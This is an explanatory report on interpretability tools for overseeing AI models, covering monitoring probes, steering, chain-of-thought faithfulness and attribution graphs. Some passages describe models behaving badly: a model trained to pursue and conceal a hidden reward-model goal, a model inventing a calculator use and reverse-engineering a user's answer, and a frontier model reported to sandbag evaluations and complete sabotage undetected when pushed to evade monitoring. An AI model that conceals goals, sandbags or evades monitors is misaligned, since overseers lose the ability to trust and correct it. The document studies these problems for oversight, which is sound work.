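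These failures are easy to miss because the probe keeps producing scores, and a week with few alarms could mean either that there were few attacks or that the probe missed 99% of them. An agency could guard against this by regularly running known bad examples through the live system and checking that they raise flags, particularly after the developer changes the model or users start to submit a new kind of document.

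### Where companies use probes

A false alarm does less harm when another machine checks it before a person does. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for a probe's score. Software lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model reads only the prompts in between, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Google used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

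Anthropic has developed a similar system to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, and used one-fortieth of the compute of a single language-model classifier that read everything.

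At that rate, 10,000 exchanges would produce five flags. False alarms are only some of all alarms, so the false alarm rate must also be about 0.05% or lower, which is below the 0.095% needed in the earlier example. The rate an operator would want is therefore achievable, at least with two stages and a narrowly defined harm. This doesn't show that half of Anthropic's alarms are right, because requests for help with such weapons may be far rarer than 1 in 1,000.

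Google's probes classify what a user asked for, and Anthropic's detect whether an exchange contains dangerous information. Neither estimates whether an answer is correct. The developers act on the flags themselves, for example by refusing a request, so these systems were not built to help an operator decide whether to trust a report. But they show that a probe can run on every exchange of a frontier model at an acceptable cost.

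### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make probes more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A plain probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that fit the training examples only by accident. A probe restricted to a few features with clear meanings might learn fewer of these accidental patterns.

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included disguises absent from the training set. The plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't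 fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and others like it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also found that plain probes detected deception better than sparse autoencoders did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where they had at first looked promising.

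The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless examples contained questions. A plain probe could have learned the same shortcut and scored well without detecting harm. The researchers corrected the data before the main comparison, so the autoencoder contributed to the excellent score of the plain probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can expose such flaws too.

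Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment is only weak evidence about whether an autoencoder's features are accurate, because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers. He would rather test whether people who understand the features can remove the misleading ones. He also argued that a probe used only to classify outputs shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody learns anything from the direction it has found. On that view, the success of linear probes supports using them for monitoring that takes little compute, but gives little support to research into how models work.

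The main evidence on the other side comes from a vendor, Goodfire. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that detect names, addresses and other personal information in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train the probes only on invented messages, but it tested them on real ones. Probes based on autoencoder features caught more personal information in the real messages than plain or attention probes did, and Rakuten put them into use. Goodfire reports that they cost 10 to 500 times less than language models with comparable accuracy.

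The result may differ because the messages were partly in Japanese and the task was to label each token rather than a whole prompt. On English text alone, the plain probe did better in tests on synthetic data. A small conventional language model that Goodfire had trained for the same task matched the autoencoder probes on one measure and beat them on another. An agency therefore has little reason to insist on either kind of probe, and should compare both with a small trained classifier on its own data.

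### What a flag leaves out

Agencies may have very few labelled examples of the failures they want a probe to detect, and the known ones may be classified. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) claims in its title that a few are enough for training. If that holds for intelligence work, it would remove a serious obstacle, but a handful of examples is too few to measure how well the finished probe performs. If a probe catches 9 of 10 known failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to nearly 100%. An agency would need to test the probe on about 3,000 good outputs, with no false alarms, to be reasonably confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

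A flag also doesn't show what triggered it. From a score of 0.83 beside "grain depot", the analyst can tell that the activations resemble those from earlier unsupported claims, but not whether the image is too old, the caption is wrong or the probe has reacted to an unusual phrase. Highlights on individual words would at least show her where to start checking.

A missing flag can also mislead her. In the example of 10,000 outputs, she could reasonably give unflagged outputs less attention because only about one in 20,000 is bad, but that figure assumes the probe catches 95% of bad outputs. If the probe has stopped working on the kind of document she is reviewing, a missing flag is no evidence that the output is fine, yet the experiments on overreliance suggest that she may take it as approval. The screen should therefore distinguish between "checked, no problem found" and "this probe has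 not been tested on this kind of input".

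## Whether reading a model's internals lets anyone correct its errors

When a probe flags "grain depot" as unsupported, the analyst still has to work out what the image shows. Software that could use the same signal to correct the answer would help her more. Researchers have tried this by changing activations while a model runs, with poor results so far. In the most direct test, on medical cases, the best method fixed about a quarter of the model's errors. Sending flagged cases to a person looks more promising, but that study did not test it.

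### Editing a model's state

Steering tries to correct errors by changing an activation h to h + αφ, where φ is a chosen direction. A researcher can compute φ by averaging the activations from cases the model got right and subtracting the average of those from cases it got wrong. She hopes that adding αφ will move a case the model would get wrong towards those it gets right.

A concept bottleneck builds a means of correction into the model itself. Its designers route part of the computation through a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, such as "allergic reaction". For each concept the model computes a strength s between 0 and 1, and it passes on the sum

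f = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …,

where each e is a vector that represents one concept. If the model has overlooked an allergic reaction, a user can set that strength to 1, and the later layers receive the changed sum.

Both methods can fail even when a probe reads the relevant fact perfectly, because later layers may not use that fact. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and h₁ is 1 for urgent cases and 0 for all others. If the next layer computes 0·h₁ + 2·h₂, a probe that reads h₁ will detect every urgent case, but changing h₁ will not alter the output. Training a probe finds a direction that separates two groups of examples, whether or not the model uses that direction.

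### Four methods on 400 medical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested methods for correcting model errors in triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. Physicians judged that 144 of 400 short cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the rest were harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the hazards, or 45%. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 medical concepts, caught 51, or 35%. Yet a probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call the difference between what the probe detected and what Qwen caught a "knowledge-action gap".

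They tried to close the gap with four methods. In Steerling, they overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and held 20 hazard features at the average level found in detected hazards. The other two methods, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", are nearly the same operation. Both add the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

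| Method and setting | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Concept bottleneck: hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Control: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder: hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Control: random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
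| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Control: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Control: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases that a physician wrote for the study.

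Overriding concepts in Steerling's concept bottleneck undid about half of the model's correct detections, and overriding random concepts worked about as well as overriding the relevant ones (p = 0.84). Switching off the hazard concepts fixed 17 errors, although it should have made the model less likely to detect hazards. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept strengths were below 0.01, so the concept layer contributed almost nothing to the computation. A user could have read the concept labels and changed the concept strengths with little effect on the answer.

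The sparse autoencoder identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 altered no answers, even at double strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. That may be right, although a random perturbation at layer 23 changed 14 answers, so the model doesn't compensate for every change. Replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction would also normally change a few answers, so a programming fault could also explain the result. The autoencoder itself was weak. The team trained it on only these 400 cases, and about 9% of its features were active on each token, which is high for a sparse autoencoder.

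The separator vector did best, but at strength 10 it corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and broke 4 correct answers. The team ran out of computing time before it could test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the separator vector had a net gain of 10 cases and the random direction had a net loss of 6, so the choice of direction probably mattered.

### How far the medical result can be trusted

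Even the best result may be too favourable. The researchers tested the separator vector on the same 144 hazards they used to build it, and they report no results for steering on the 256 harmless cases. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often in all cases would fix missed hazards but also create false alarms. Without steering, Qwen correctly dismissed 216 harmless cases. If steering turned 24% of those into false alarms, matching the share of missed hazards it corrected, it would add 52 false alarms while correcting 19 missed hazards.

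Some of the changes at strength 1 may have nothing to do with steering. The team generated Qwen's baseline answers with random sampling, but in the steered runs the software always picked the most likely next word. If the team compared these two sets of answers, as the matching totals suggest, a few would have changed even without steering. That could explain why two supposedly meaningful directions and a random one each fixed as many answers as they broke.

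Scoring by keyword caused a larger problem. Software counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a listed phrase, such as "call your doctor". But Qwen often addressed the care coordinator instead and wrote, for example, "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When scored with a broader list, Qwen detected 105 of the 144 hazards (73%), so about half of its 79 "missed" hazards were apparently scoring errors. Basu and colleagues reply that they applied the same rule with and without steering. But they also used that rule to sort the cases from which they built the steering vector. The vector may therefore partly encode a difference in phrasing, and some of the 19 "fixed" answers may differ from the originals only in wording.

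The size of the gap is also uncertain. The paper calculates it as 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards caught, 45%, from the probe's AUROC, but these are different kinds of quantity. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were right in 70% under the original scoring.

The probe may also have learned to recognise where a case came from. Hazards appeared in 132 of the 200 physician-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A classifier that flagged every physician-written case would catch 92% of the hazards and wrongly flag 27% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The paper reports Qwen's answers separately for each group, but gives the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases combined.

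The combined AUROC of 0.982 still puts rough limits on the AUROC within each half. The 144 hazards and 256 harmless cases form 36,864 pairs, and the probe ranked about 670 of them the wrong way round. If all those mistakes fell within the physician-written half, which has 8,976 pairs, the AUROC there would still be about 0.92, so the probe did more than recognise which source a case came from. If they all fell among the real messages, which have only 2,256 pairs, the AUROC there would be about 0.7. The probe could therefore have been excellent on invented cases but mediocre on real messages, the kind it would meet in use.

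It is also unclear whether Qwen's activations represented the hazard itself. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where activations mostly reflect individual words. Much of its success could come from vocabulary, such as drug names, rather than from any inference about the patient.

### Steering against prompting

Evidence from other tasks supports the distinction between detecting and correcting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two small Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the detection test, each method had to recognise text that contained a concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model work the concept into an answer to an unrelated request. Another language model rated how well the answer expressed the concept (a), addressed the request (b) and read as fluent text (c), each from 0 to 2. The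 overall score was

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

or 0 if any rating was 0. An answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the request therefore scores nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
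| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, which is another reason not to treat a high probe score as evidence of what a model has understood.

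Later work has narrowed the gap with prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same push at every token. In their method, a small probe uses the activation at each token to set the steering strength, and they train the method to imitate the effect of a successful prompt. On AxBench, it scored higher than prompting on both the smaller model (0.871 vs. 0.731) and the larger one (1.120 vs. 1.075).

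Steering did not consistently beat prompting at getting models to follow format instructions, but the two worked well together. Gemma-2 9B followed 85.7% of these instructions with prompting alone and 93.1% with steering added. On some other models, the combination made the text less coherent.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method scored higher than prompting in three models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA is closer to a test of error correction than AxBench, where prompting still scored higher. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders, reporting that better-chosen features steered models about as well as LoRA did, but not as well as prompts. But they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than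 in production.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured side effects on mathematics, general knowledge, bias and resistance to misuse. The side effects generally grew with steering strength. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects, not even the one that had beaten prompting on AxBench. This comparison depends partly on giving eleven side effects equal weight, and an agency might care much more about some than others. For most methods on the smaller model, answers also lost more relevance when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than in English, which is a concern for analysts who work with foreign sources.

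None of these tests quite matches the analyst's problem. Someone steering a model towards a concept knows what she wants the answer to contain, but the analyst doesn't know whether "grain depot" is wrong or what should replace it. The analyst also usually lacks the access to a frontier model that steering requires. Orgad and colleagues class steering and concept bottlenecks as actions for developers, and say a useful method should beat prompting and finetuning without harming other abilities. To fix a recurring fault, developers can retrain the model instead, and Basu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may succeed where steering failed.

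### Sending the case to a person

Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe as an independent monitor that flags likely errors for human review. A simple rule would be to refer a case whenever the probe indicates a hazard and the model's answer doesn't. Such a monitor works even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, and it leaves the model's correct answers unchanged unless a reviewer changes them.

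The study's probe was 96% accurate, misclassifying 15 of the 400 cases. Even if all 15 were among the 79 hazards that Qwen was scored as missing, the rule would have sent the other 64 to a person, whereas steering fixed 19. The rule would also have referred at most 15 harmless cases that Qwen had correctly dismissed. But the 15 errors could include all 12 hazards among the real messages, in which case the rule would have been no help on ordinary traffic.

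A proper test would therefore use only cases from the setting where people will rely on the system. Qwen missed 9 hazards in 200 real messages. At that rate, physicians would need to label about 2,200 messages for researchers to collect 100 misses. Researchers would also have to fix the probe's threshold in advance and score the answers by reading them rather than by searching for keywords.

Evaluators should then compare the probe with simpler ways to choose cases for review, such as a word-counting classifier, a second model that reads the case, or the model's own stated confidence. Each method should refer the same number of cases to human reviewers, because any method will catch more errors if it refers more cases.

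Catching an error is only useful if the reviewer corrects it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and the probe flags 40 of the wrong ones and 48 of the right ones for review. If reviewers fix 70% of the wrong outputs they see and introduce errors into 5% of the right ones, they will make 28 corrections and about 2 new errors. If they instead reviewed 88 outputs chosen at random, they would see only 4 or 5 wrong ones, correct about 3 and introduce about 4 new errors. The benefit depends on both the probe's accuracy and the reviewers' skill.

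A trial could measure all of this by randomly assigning cases to probe-based referral or to another referral rule that uses the same amount of reviewing time. The main result would be the number of wrong outputs that people acted on, including those the probe never flagged. The trial should also record delays. A hospital may be able to wait an hour for a second opinion, but an analyst with two minutes needs a colleague who is already available, or permission to leave the claim out of her report.

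## How far researchers can trace why a model gave an answer

A colleague can correct a flagged claim without knowing why the model made it, but someone who has to account for the claim later needs to know why. Suppose the model called the compound a grain depot, the unit treated it as one, and it turned out to be a barracks. To find out how the model got from the input to its answer, a compliance officer could read the model's chain of thought, ask researchers for an attribution graph, have a second model describe the activations in words, or use a model designed to be easier to interpret.

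| Route | Access needed | Time | Usual test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The text, if the developer shows it | Seconds to minutes | Change the input and see whether the reasoning mentions the change |
| Attribution graph | Weights, activations and a trained replacement model | Hours for a short prompt | Suppress or swap features in the original model |
| Plain-language readout | Activations and a second model trained to describe them | Seconds to read, much longer to check | Compare it with causes that researchers planted |
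| Model built to be readable | Control over training, or a model that someone has already trained this way | Depends on the design | Disable the readable part and see whether the behaviour disappears |

### Reading the chain of thought

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The model's score is

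faithfulness = switches where the model acknowledges the hint / all switches.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so an agency would have to test the particular model it uses. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% across all the models for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's suggested answer.

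The rate also depends on which text an overseer can see. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and mostly state the answer. In either case, a record of only the final answers will omit most of these acknowledgements.

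These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, two of the methods gave the same classification barely more often than chance would predict.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what such tests measure. It maintains that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. For example, a caption that reads "agricultural district" might lead the model to look for silos, and its reasoning might then describe only the silos. That reasoning could accurately describe the later steps, but a compliance officer reading it would not learn that a different caption would have produced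 a different answer, which may be what she most needs to know.

Hint tests measure a model's habits over many questions, but an officer with a single chain of thought has no planted hint to look for. She could ask someone to edit the reasoning. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut chains short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. If the model still answers "grain depot" after someone deletes every sentence about silos, it probably didn't need those sentences. This test requires software that lets an investigator edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

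Lindsey and colleagues compared the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, with attribution graphs. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it had used the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was apparently guessing.

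In a third case, the problem included the same cosine, and the user said he had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model's last step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine.

An investigator could have caught this third case without a graph. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning reached the new number every time. In the square root problem, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. With the graph, the researchers could also describe how the suggestion shaped the reasoning, but not why the model used the suggestion at all. They chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which an investigator often won't have.

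The chain of thought may be getting less useful to overseers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has lower "monitorability" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. A chain of thought can be good enough for this even if it omits some causes of the answer. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

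OpenAI cautions that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it suggests the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit may not help the analyst much, because a model might need only a sentence or two of reasoning to name a building. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

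### Testing the path from Dallas to Austin

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph has two paths that contribute to the answer "Austin". One goes from Dallas through Texas, and the other goes directly from Dallas to Austin, as though the model had memorised that the two names go together.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

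The most convincing test was replacing the Texas features with California features, because the researchers had a specific wrong answer to look for, "Sacramento", and the model gave it. They took the California features from a second graph, for the same question about Oakland. Similar swaps also worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

Other tests in this research provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a change over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. Some effects on features match the graph automatically because of how the researchers make the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output, which don't have this problem.

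"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. Suppose each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds. Each explained answer would then take about 12 hours. That would easily be practical for an inquiry into a fatal strike, but tracing all 200 claims that an analyst reviews would take 600 hours and explain about 50 of them.

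Tracing an answer takes hours even for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic says it will need a better method, and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results, to handle the thousands of words in modern chains of thought. For most frontier models, an agency would also need the developer's help.

### What the graphs leave out

Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. The best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next word as the original in 50% of cases. This was a fairly hard test because they had excluded words that the original predicted very confidently. To study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the two models' outputs match exactly. Even with these corrections, when they made the same change inside both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over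 subsequent layers.

A graph also becomes less complete as researchers make it easier to read. Its completeness score roughly measures how much of the input to its most important nodes the graph accounts for. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. After the researchers pruned it to 27 nodes, few enough that an investigator might be able to study them in one sitting, it scored 0.58.

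Multiple-choice questions are a particular problem. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1945 as option B. The model correctly chose B, but the graph showed little more than a feature for text following "(B)" leading it to write "B". It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that depended on the attention steps, and the method treats attention patterns as given. A graph for the question "grain depot, barracks or cement works?" could be just as uninformative.

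*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to explain why a model attends to one part of the text from another, which earlier graphs did not explain. The method identifies which pairs of features interact. More recent graphs may therefore explain attention better, but the interactions also give researchers more to interpret.

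An invented answer can also be hard to trace because the graphs show only active features by default, and the explanation may lie in an inactive one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally on, and features for familiar names and facts switch them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to find out why these "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Someone investigating the Chinese ship report could compare the analyst's question with the same question about a ship whose cargo the files didn't mention.

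Researchers also sometimes mislabel the features. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Such mistakes are easier to detect in addition because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active, whereas they can't test every possible intelligence report.

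### A model trained to hide its goal

A model could also have a goal that it doesn't disclose. Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that Marks and colleagues trained to have one. It was trained on documents about a fictional study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and legal answers that tell the reader to call the emergency services.

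Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model learned to conceal its motive when asked about it. It also began to exploit preferences they had not trained it on, which suggests it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, not just separate habits.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this goal in the model's internals. They found a feature for the supposed preferences that was active in all 100 short texts formatted as conversations between a human and an assistant. When they removed that formatting, the feature was active in only one of them.

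The researchers also tested whether this feature and several related ones affected the model's answers. Suppressing them reduced the probability of a verse about the poem itself from about 48% to about 12%. In another test, the model listed top law schools and then usually added unrelated civic advice. Out of 50 answers, 42% mentioned calling the emergency services and 56% encouraged voting. When the researchers suppressed the features, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

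The chocolate example had a different cause. When a user asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the features for the hidden goal contributed only weakly. Most of the influence came from features that are active for recipes in general, so training had apparently also created a direct habit of suggesting chocolate. Someone who read only the answers could not have told whether they came from the habit or the goal.

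These tests are good evidence that the planted goal affected the answers, but they don't show that a graph would reveal a goal nobody suspected. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal, and they could recognise the main feature because it was most active on the training documents that described the fictional study. They also had the weights, and they trained a replacement with 10 million features for this one model. An outside inspector would need similar access, including to the training data, and would start without knowing what to look for.

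### Descriptions of activations in words

Plain-language readouts could save much of the time that researchers spend labelling features. The simplest tools of this kind produce single words. The logit lens takes the step that turns a model's final activation into token scores and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

scores = U·h,

where h is the earlier activation and U is the model's own table of output weights. For the question about Dallas, a middle layer might give a high score to "Texas". Earlier layers may encode information differently, so a refinement called the tuned lens first adjusts h with a transformation learned separately for each layer. Neither tool can express a sentence such as "the caption outweighs the image".

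LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning a model to be an "activation verbaliser", a category that also includes natural language autoencoders. Each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. After training, an investigator can ask "Which source is the model relying on?" and get an answer in seconds.

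The verbaliser's answer can be fluent but wrong. Researchers can label an activation with facts about the text that produced it, but they rarely have labels for what caused the model's output, since that is what they want to find out. They therefore train the verbaliser far more on describing text than on identifying causes. When the activation is unclear, the verbaliser can give whatever answer is usually right. Even an accurate description can mislead, because the information may be present in the activation without affecting the output. The medical probe, for example, detected hazards that the model then missed.

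Some researchers hope that a model will be better than outsiders at describing its own internals. Barez and colleagues call this the "privileged access hypothesis" and list it among the field's core hypotheses, not its established findings. If a model has been trained not to mention a hidden goal, a verbaliser (a tool that describes a model's internals in words) built from a copy of that model might also avoid mentioning it.

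Researchers can test a verbaliser by adding a possible cause to the model's input and checking whether the readout mentions it. Suppose they run the model on 40 captioned images, then rerun it without the captions, and find that the caption determined the answer in 20 cases and made no difference in the other 20. If the readout gives the caption as the cause in 18 of the first 20 cases and 12 of the others, it is right in only 18 of those 30 cases, or 60%. Testing only the first 20 cases would have suggested 90% accuracy.

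Researchers should also compare the verbaliser with a language model that reads only the prompt and the answer. If that model identifies the caption equally often, the activations added no information. Researchers can then edit the readout, convert the edited text back into an activation and check whether the output changes as expected. Work on natural language autoencoders used this test, changing a rabbit to a mouse in the readout. An edit that works shows that the readout captured something the model uses, though the rest of the readout may still be invented.

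These tests take much longer than reading the text, but researchers can run most of them in advance and report an error rate for each kind of statement. An operator shouldn't rely on readouts without error rates. An investigator could still use those readouts to decide what to test, because a false lead would only waste a rerun.

### Models built to be easier to read

Researchers could avoid some of this work if the model were simpler inside. In weight-sparse training, they force most of a model's weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million connections. Limiting each neuron to ten inputs leaves 10,000, and a researcher can trace a path through the layer much more easily. Barez and colleagues group this with methods that make features or attention sparse, under the heading "interpretability by design".

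A layer limited to 1% of its connections is less capable than a full layer of the same size. Designers can compensate by adding neurons, but the model then needs more computing power to perform as well. A customer would have to accept a weaker or more expensive model to get one that investigators can trace. That trade-off might suit a narrow task, such as checking whether a document supports a claim, better than open-ended analysis.

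Designers can also build systems in which the explanation helps produce the answer. In a method that Young attributes to Lyu and colleagues, a language model translates a question into a short computer program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. For the compound, the program might return "grain depot" if the image contains at least four silos and a rail spur. Anyone can read that rule and know that it produced the answer. But the rule doesn't explain why the model counted a particular cylinder as a silo, and Young notes that the approach fails for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program.

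A readable part of a model is useful as an explanation only if the model's answers depend on it. In the medical study, the concept bottleneck had thousands of readable concepts that contributed almost nothing to the answers. A buyer could check for this by disabling the readable part. If the model answers as well as before, the readable part doesn't produce its answers.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

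Every method that looks inside a model faces the objection that more than one explanation may pass the same tests. A statistical model is "identifiable" if the data single out one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used small networks for which they could list almost every candidate explanation.

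One of their networks learned XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one input is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. There are different ways to compute this function, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

Two ways of computing XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) can give the right output for every input but involve different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and tested every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then matched the neurons in each circuit to logical steps and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. Most of these interpretations were incompatible with one another.

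Interpretability researchers can reply that they don't rely on matching outputs, and that causal tests would eliminate most of these candidates. Méloux and colleagues examined this by testing whether the network responds to changes as a given formula predicts. In the first formula above, the inputs 1 and 0 make "A and B" equal to 0, and the output is 1. If a researcher changes the value of "A and B" to 1, as it would be for the inputs 1 and 1, the formula's output becomes 0. She then makes the equivalent change in the network by taking the neurons that supposedly represent "A and B" and replacing their activations with those they have for the inputs 1 and 1. If the network's output also becomes 0, the explanation passes that test.

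Causal tests narrowed the choice, but they seldom reduced it to one explanation. The researchers tested two formulas on the XOR network, and 159 ways of locating them in its neurons passed every test, including some for each formula. As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that passed the causal tests rose from 8 to 3,700. For explanations that started from circuits, the median rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation that passed the causal tests.

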